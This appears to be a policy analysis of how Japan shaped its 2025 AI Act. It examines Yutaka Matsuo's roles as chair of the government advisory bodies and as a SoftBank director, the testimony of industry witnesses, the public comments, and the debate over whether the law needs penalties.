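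Matsuo argues in his slides that AI worries people less in Japan than in countries where people fear unemployment, because Japan is ageing and urgently needs the help. At the June 2025 meeting, a council member, unnamed in the minutes, made a similar argument. The member said that vacancies for programmers were already falling in the United States, while Japan was short of workers and needed to raise productivity. In the member's view, this put Japan in perhaps the best position of any country to use generative AI.

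The argument is plausible for the country as a whole. If a hospital can't fill its vacancies, software that writes up patients' notes can let the existing staff see more patients without anyone losing a job. But a national labour shortage doesn't protect every worker. Generative AI mostly does desk work, and an office worker whose job disappears may not be able or willing to become a carer or a builder. For physical jobs, the argument depends on robots, which Matsuo expects to become much more dexterous.

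Another member at the same meeting gave Japan's entertainment industry as a counterexample. It has serious staff shortages and long hours, the member said, yet many creators oppose AI because they worry about copyright and about sacrificing quality for efficiency. The member attributed their opposition partly to a poor understanding of AI, and wanted the government to educate them as well as clarify their rights. But creators can understand AI and still object to unpaid copying.

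### Is Matsuo "promotion-first"?

The label "AI-friendly" fits Matsuo's priorities better than his view of risk. At the 2024 roundtable he said that many kinds of risk needed attention. He wanted more clarity about the data that models learn from, and research on guardrails to prevent dangerous or discriminatory output. Son's reported remarks contain nothing as specific on risk.

Matsuo placed Japan and Britain between the EU, which he thought had taken a strong regulatory position, and the United States, which focused on innovation. He called Japan's response "very impressive", though he chaired the council advising on that policy and so was partly assessing his own work. He was mainly concerned that policy should work for the economy, and at the roundtable he neither rejected nor requested binding rules. In May 2024, the Foreign Press Center Japan invited him to brief foreign journalists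 on what Japan needed to do to lead in international rule-making, according to FPCJ's *Video Report* (2024).

Matsuo's one clear request to the government at the roundtable was for legal certainty. He said staff at Japanese companies avoid taking responsibility, so even a remote legal risk can stop a project. He cited suggestions that Singapore's copyright law might apply when a Japanese company trains AI on a server in Singapore. He also said that people had asked whether a language model trained on personal information might itself count as personal information, and that legal experts could only answer that it might. Matsuo wanted the government to set precedents so that individual employees would not have to take responsibility.

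Official guidance would help in both cases. Matsuo saw almost no risk in the Singapore case, so reassurance there would have little downside. But the second question affects people whose details may be inside the model, and a precedent that reassures companies could leave those people unable to have their information corrected or removed. The government could protect the employee who follows its guidance while keeping the company responsible for harm.

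### Matsuo's seat on SoftBank's board

Matsuo has been an outside director of SoftBank Group since June 2019, so he already held the post when he became chair of the AI Strategy Council in 2023 and of its study group in 2024. His April 2025 slides list all three positions on one page. He remained on the board after the shareholders' meeting of 24 June 2026, according to SoftBank Group's *Personnel Change and Formation of Board Directors* (2026). He has also been a director of Panasonic Holdings since June 2025.

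Matsuo attended all 11 SoftBank board meetings in fiscal 2025 and sits on the committee that advises on nominations and pay. The company credits him with proposals on long-term group strategy. He owns no SoftBank shares.

SoftBank has registered Matsuo with the Tokyo Stock Exchange as an "independent officer", and SoftBank Group's *Biography* (2024) states that he meets the legal definition of an external director. These tests exist mainly to protect shareholders from directors who are too close to management. They don't address whether a government adviser on AI should have a duty to a company so heavily invested in AI.

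The two roles overlap in public. In *Driving Toward ASI with a Bold Balance of Offense and Defense*, part of SoftBank Group's annual report, Matsuo (2025) wrote as a director about the AI law that his study group had helped prepare. The minutes of the June 2025 council meeting list him only as a University of Tokyo professor. The Cabinet Office's minutes of the AI Strategy Expert Panel from November 2025 do the same, although they give company affiliations for members from Sony, NEC and other firms. Matsuo hasn't hidden the SoftBank post, but someone reading only those minutes wouldn't learn of it.

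There appears to have been no public dispute about the arrangement, and no published defence of it by Matsuo, SoftBank or the government. It is unclear what the government requires its AI advisers to disclose, or whether they must step aside when a decision affects a company they serve.

The board seat creates a potential conflict of interest, but it is not evidence that Matsuo has favoured SoftBank. Like most researchers in his field, he would have good reason to promote AI without it. Better evidence would come from a decision where SoftBank's interests differed from those of other companies, such as who receives public money for data centres. Listing members' directorships in the minutes would take almost no effort and would make such cases easier to spot.

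## How did the three shape and receive the 2025 Act?

Matsuo played the most direct role in the Act because he chaired both bodies that prepared it. Keidanren had a representative on one of them, and SoftBank Corp. sent comments on the draft proposals. During the drafting, the government set aside the idea of legal duties for developers of the most powerful AI models, as some of the companies it consulted had urged.

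### The idea of rules for powerful models

In May 2024 the Cabinet Office's AI Strategy Team set out how Japan might regulate AI. It had begun this work in November 2023, after critics suggested that voluntary rules might not reduce the risks enough and that healthy competition might even need regulation. The team wrote that innovation and guardrails are compatible, because innovation itself needs suitable guardrails.

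The team sorted companies by role and level of risk. It thought the government should avoid regulating developers of low-risk AI, many of them start-ups and researchers. Existing laws for each industry, such as those on medical devices and self-driving cars, could deal with many high-risk uses. But it thought Japan should consider backing up the guidelines with a law for developers of high-impact models. The law might require them to set up risk management and disclose information. The team noted that the EU and the United States, despite their differences, both placed some duties on these developers.

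The team favoured "co-regulation", in which the law states the basic duties and officials and companies write the details together, so that the rules could change as fast as the technology. But it also saw a danger that regulators who can't see inside AI systems would fall under the influence of the companies they regulate. It proposed gathering specialists in a public-private body such as Japan's new AI Safety Institute, which would help only if they were independent of the companies.

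The team didn't commit to a law. It noted that regulation could increase the use of AI by reassuring users, but could also impose costs, discourage companies and be hard to enforce against developers abroad.

### The study group and its witnesses

At the AI Institutional Study Group's first meeting, on 2 August 2024, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida gave the group four principles, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回） 合同会議 議事要旨* (2024). He wanted Japan to combine risk control with innovation, keep its rules flexible, make them compatible with international ones, and buy and use AI properly in government.

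Five of the group's fourteen members came from companies or industry associations. One of them, Miho Naganuma, represented Keidanren's digital economy committee and worked for the electronics company NEC. The group also included academics, lawyers and one representative of a consumer organisation.

The minutes record members' remarks without names. At the launch, one member called for an "AI-Powered" society, which is Keidanren's phrase. Other members disagreed with each other about binding law. One wanted little new regulation for now, but suggested that developers of AI models report to the government regularly and after serious incidents. Another warned that if Japan's rules were stricter than America's, developing AI in Japan would have no advantage.

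One member who had explained Japan's voluntary guidelines to foreign companies said they moved on to other subjects once they heard there was no penalty. This member still wanted binding law used sparingly, but thought Japan might need legal force to get information from developers.

The group then heard fifteen witnesses over three sessions, nine of them companies. Two Japanese AI companies made the case against a new regulatory law on 10 September, as Japan's Cabinet Office's *第3回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024) records:

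- **ABEJA** argued that the risk depends on what people use AI for, so existing laws for each field, together with soft law, would work best. It also saw little value in making developers disclose their safety tests while there was no common method for comparing the results.
- **Preferred Networks** argued that developers and their customers both fear for their reputations, so the market would weed out unethical AI. It wanted legislation only where that failed. It also thought that Japan could never catch up if it started with strict rules and relaxed them later.

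ABEJA's argument is strong for most products. A hospital that uses AI to read scans already has safety rules to follow, and a second set written for AI in general might add little. The argument is weaker for general-purpose models, because a hospital can't check whether the model underneath its software would also help someone attack a power grid. The developer is much better placed to find that out before releasing the model.

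Preferred Networks' argument is strongest when a bad product would hurt the customer, but it fails for scams and sexual deepfakes, where the customer wants the harmful output. When a member asked what existing law failed to cover, the company's representative couldn't think of a particular example.

The delivery company Yamato also warned that too much regulation was itself a risk. But it complained that nobody had settled which responsibilities belonged to government and which to companies, and that this was slowing things down.

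At the end of the session, one member said that the broad direction was becoming clear from industry's point of view, and hoped to discuss the views of the general public and of other countries next. Two days later the group heard Google, Microsoft, Meta, NTT, Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation and one professor. No witness at any of the three sessions came from a creators' or consumers' organisation. Creators were absent partly because other government bodies were dealing with copyright. That reason doesn't apply to consumer groups, though one of them had a seat on the study group.

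### Why the government changed course

The study group did not meet again until 26 December 2024. On that day it and the AI Strategy Council approved a draft of the Interim Report, which proposed no special duties for developers of large models. The final version, which the Cabinet Office published in February 2025, gives several reasons for relying on existing laws and guidelines:

- Penalties make rules more effective, but they can hold back the field. Rules that carry them also have to be precise, which takes time.
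- Japanese companies take the law seriously, so a new rule could make them more hesitant than it needs to.
- The size of a model is a poor guide to its power, because some smaller models now perform very well.
- Existing laws already deal with many of the harms that AI can cause.

The council and study group concluded that legislation should regulate companies only where voluntary efforts could not be expected to work. They still wanted a law to give the government's new AI headquarters clear authority over policy and to secure companies' cooperation when the government gathers information or investigates serious incidents.

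The point about law-abiding companies applies mainly to Japanese ones, while foreign companies supply much of the generative AI that people in Japan use. JEITA, the electronics industry association, made this objection in its comments on the draft. If Japanese companies follow even voluntary guidelines, binding rules would matter most for developers who don't. The point about size is a good objection to a threshold based on computing power, but the government could instead base duties on what a model can do in tests.

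The Interim Report includes a table that matches each risk with the relevant existing laws. The only risk with no law listed is humans losing control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people across most tasks. The draft also listed no law for cases where a person becomes absorbed in conversations with an AI and commits suicide, but the secretariat added the Basic Act on Suicide Prevention after a member of the public suggested it. However, listing a relevant law doesn't show that officials could use it against the provider of a harmful chatbot.

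Events outside the study group probably mattered too. In CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, Hiroki Habuka points to Donald Trump's return to the presidency, the EU's second thoughts about regulation, and Japan's October 2024 election. The Liberal Democratic Party lost its majority in that election, which made ambitious legislation harder to pass.

The timing supports some of this explanation. The Japanese and American elections both fell between the last hearing and the draft. Trump repealed Biden's AI order only on 20 January 2025, more than three weeks after the draft appeared, so only the expectation of a repeal could have influenced the drafters. The Interim Report mentions the repeal as background, not as a reason. Habuka himself rules out the success of the Chinese model DeepSeek in January as a cause, because the draft had already rejected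 rules based on size alone.

### What the public comments asked for

The government took comments on the draft for four weeks from 27 December. It received 4,557, according to the Cabinet Office. Of these, 4,217 came from 1,868 individuals and 340 from 38 organisations. NEC, Fujitsu and Hitachi are on the list of organisations, but Keidanren is not. Keidanren had less need to comment than most, since its representative had sat on the study group that wrote the draft.

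Many individuals thought existing laws and guidelines were not enough and asked for rules with penalties. They feared sexual deepfakes, false information, and AI that copies artists' work after training on it without permission. Some wanted developers to disclose their training data, and some wanted the owners of that data among the members and witnesses. One proposed that Japan should aim to be the country with the least anxiety about generative AI rather than the one where it is easiest to develop. People who feel strongly are more likely to send comments, so the number of comments doesn't measure opinion among the public as a whole.

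Most of the technology companies and their associations supported the general approach but wanted clear definitions, rules compatible with those abroad, and limits on what the government could ask them to reveal. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, opposed penalties because they could discourage research, and thought duties without penalties would be effective enough. Amazon urged caution about requiring companies to disclose training data or explain how their AI reaches its results.

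Organisations representing creators and publishers disagreed with them. The newspaper publishers' association wanted AI companies to be required to disclose training data, and the record industry's association wanted mandatory labels on AI-generated content. An association of anime workers wanted compulsory watermarks, which are hidden signals that identify AI output.

SoftBank Corp. was more willing to accept rules, at least for its competitors, than Son's speeches might suggest. It said some foreign companies might weigh the risk of penalties against their profits and move into legal grey areas, so Japan should regulate foreign and domestic companies consistently. It also said Japan could not ignore its dependence on foreign AI, although SoftBank Corp.'s parent company had by then invested in OpenAI.

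SoftBank also wanted the government to move quickly on a certification scheme for safe AI. The criteria would include where a system's data and infrastructure are located and whether the system suits the culture of the country where it is offered. Customers who want their data to stay in Japan might find this useful, but it would also favour companies with data centres there, such as SoftBank.

SoftBank was cautious about new regulation in general. It asked the government to show a need for any new law first, and to think carefully before applying new rules to existing models. It said that training takes a very long time, so developers might deal with newly discovered risks by adding filters instead of retraining from scratch. That is reasonable when a filter works, but it would not be enough for a model whose dangerous abilities users can easily unlock.

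The secretariat made several changes but told the council that the substance stayed the same. In response to calls for penalties, it added that government guidelines should consider ways to reduce harmful output, disclose risks and support suitable transparency about training data. Companies also won small changes, including JEITA's proposed sentence about AI's potential for scientific discovery. The draft already suited most technology companies, so they had less to gain from this stage than the individuals did.

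### How Keidanren and Matsuo received the plan

When the council and study group discussed the draft in December 2024, an unnamed member praised its consideration for business and asked the government to listen to business as it wrote the law, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024). The member also wanted the government to set overall goals and leave detailed rules to industry.

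In February 2025, a member endorsed the final version on behalf of the business community, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025). The member said that, despite the changes in the United States, it was still just as important for Japan to use AI actively and handle its risks, to make its companies and society "AI Powered". The speaker was most likely Naganuma, since she was there for Keidanren and "AI Powered" is Keidanren's phrase, but several other members also came from business, so we can't be certain from the minutes.

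Matsuo's position is easier to establish, because the minutes name him when he speaks as chair. In December he said that Japan should avoid excessive regulation that obstructs innovation, but still take essential measures. For large general-purpose models and other AI, he supported government guidelines based on the Hiroshima AI Process, investigations of malicious cases, and monitoring of the main developers. He also asked the government to prepare a bill quickly.

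He said he was struck by the idea that the plan went beyond a choice between hard and soft law and might be the most advanced system in the world. He was referring to its combination of guidelines that can change quickly and some power for the government to investigate. That is a sensible approach to a fast-moving technology, but nobody had yet tested whether companies would cooperate.

As chair, Matsuo also influenced the procedure. In December the members let him decide on small changes before the draft went out for comment. In February he asked whether they accepted the revised version, and nobody objected.

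When the council met on 2 June 2025, after the Act passed, Matsuo summed up what the others had said, including one member's high opinion of the Act, according to Japan's Cabinet Office. He then argued mainly that Japan has more to gain because it lags behind. He also said Japan should help countries in Asia and the Global South train specialists and develop AI. He asked the government to carry out its AI policy steadily, but he did not assess the Act himself in this part of the minutes.

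Matsuo probably also gave a stronger endorsement. An unnamed member called the government's policy on generative AI splendid, said that Japan had kept up so far and should now go on the offensive, and described the Act as very important for this. The attribution to Matsuo rests only on elimination. The minutes list five members present, including him, and five unattributed statements. The other four statements deal with law, research and development, entertainment and disinformation, which match the other members' fields.

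### The case against a law without penalties

The Japanese Communist Party and Reiwa Shinsengumi, a small left-wing party, voted against the Act. Some members of the government's advisory bodies had also asked for firmer action while the Act was being prepared.

In December 2024, one member described deepfake investment scams, fake online shops, and advertising that steers people's purchases without their knowledge, and wanted strict legal regulation of fraud against consumers. Fraud is already a crime in Japan, so a new AI law might add little against the swindlers, but it could do more about the companies whose tools and platforms they use.

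Another member raised the use of AI to select job applicants. Under principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that Japan helped to write, people harmed by an AI decision should be able to get an explanation and challenge the result. The member doubted that Japanese employers were following this, and wanted ministries to check whether companies were obeying existing laws and to enforce them. This criticism is awkward for the government because it accepts the government's approach of relying on existing law, which protects people only if somebody applies it to AI.

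At the February meeting, a member agreed that innovation and regulation need not conflict, but said that if they did, the state's duty to protect life, property and rights could outweigh short-term innovation. The Interim Report also puts safety first in principle. The disagreement was over whether guidelines and advice would be enough to ensure safety.

A member at the June 2025 meeting gave the best reply to the criticism that the Act is weak on enforcement, a view the member acknowledged many people held. The member argued that officials often hesitate to use a law with penalties when it is unclear whether a company has done wrong. Without penalties, they can raise and investigate a problem sooner, and companies have less reason to be defensive. The member thought this approach would be most useful for problems that fall between several laws or in a grey area.

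This is a good argument for a mild first step but a weaker one for having no second step, because a company that ignores the government's advice loses nothing under the Act except perhaps its reputation. The earlier story about foreign companies losing interest suggests that this could be a problem. CSIS reports that Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba told parliament the planned law would let the government start with guidance and take stronger measures if that proved insufficient. The Act as passed does not provide for those stronger measures.

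### Since the Act passed

The AI Strategy Expert Panel first met on 19 September 2025 and elected Matsuo as chair. According to the Cabinet Office, he said Japan could compete with the world if it had the right strategy, and that it was time for a counter-offensive. The minister for AI, Minoru Kiuchi, had also used the term "counter-offensive" when he opened the meeting. Matsuo added that the plans had to lead to concrete action and results.

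Seven of the sixteen members present came from companies, including ABEJA's chief executive. Naganuma also attended, but she was now listed only under NEC, so her remarks don't count as a statement by Keidanren. She said companies were already improving their own arrangements, and asked for effective rules that wouldn't burden them too much. She supported guidelines based on international frameworks, and didn't want companies to have to check the guidelines against too many existing documents.

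Several academics on the panel wanted the government to go further:

- Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University, proposed a specific code of conduct for developers of foundation models that meet certain conditions. This would revive part of the May 2024 idea in the form of guidance.
- Yuko Harayama, who heads an international AI expert centre in Tokyo, wanted early action to protect teenagers, in case AI affects their development in ways that nobody can reverse.
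- Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo wanted to add the word "trustworthy" to the government's slogan about the easiest country in which to develop and use AI.

Naganuma's and Ikegai's requests are partly compatible. A code that borrows from the Hiroshima AI Process, as Ikegai suggested, would be familiar to large developers and would not affect most of NEC's customers. The requests would conflict if the code went beyond the international frameworks.

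Kiuchi told the panel that the government would review the AI Basic Plan at least once a year for the time being. The first plan followed in December 2025, and the government revised it in July 2026 after new cyber risks emerged. In August 2026 it issued principles on disclosing training data, a subject many individuals had raised in comments on the draft. A review of the Act itself has been on a government council's agenda since October. In that review, the government can reconsider penalties, as the Liberal Democratic Party has asked.
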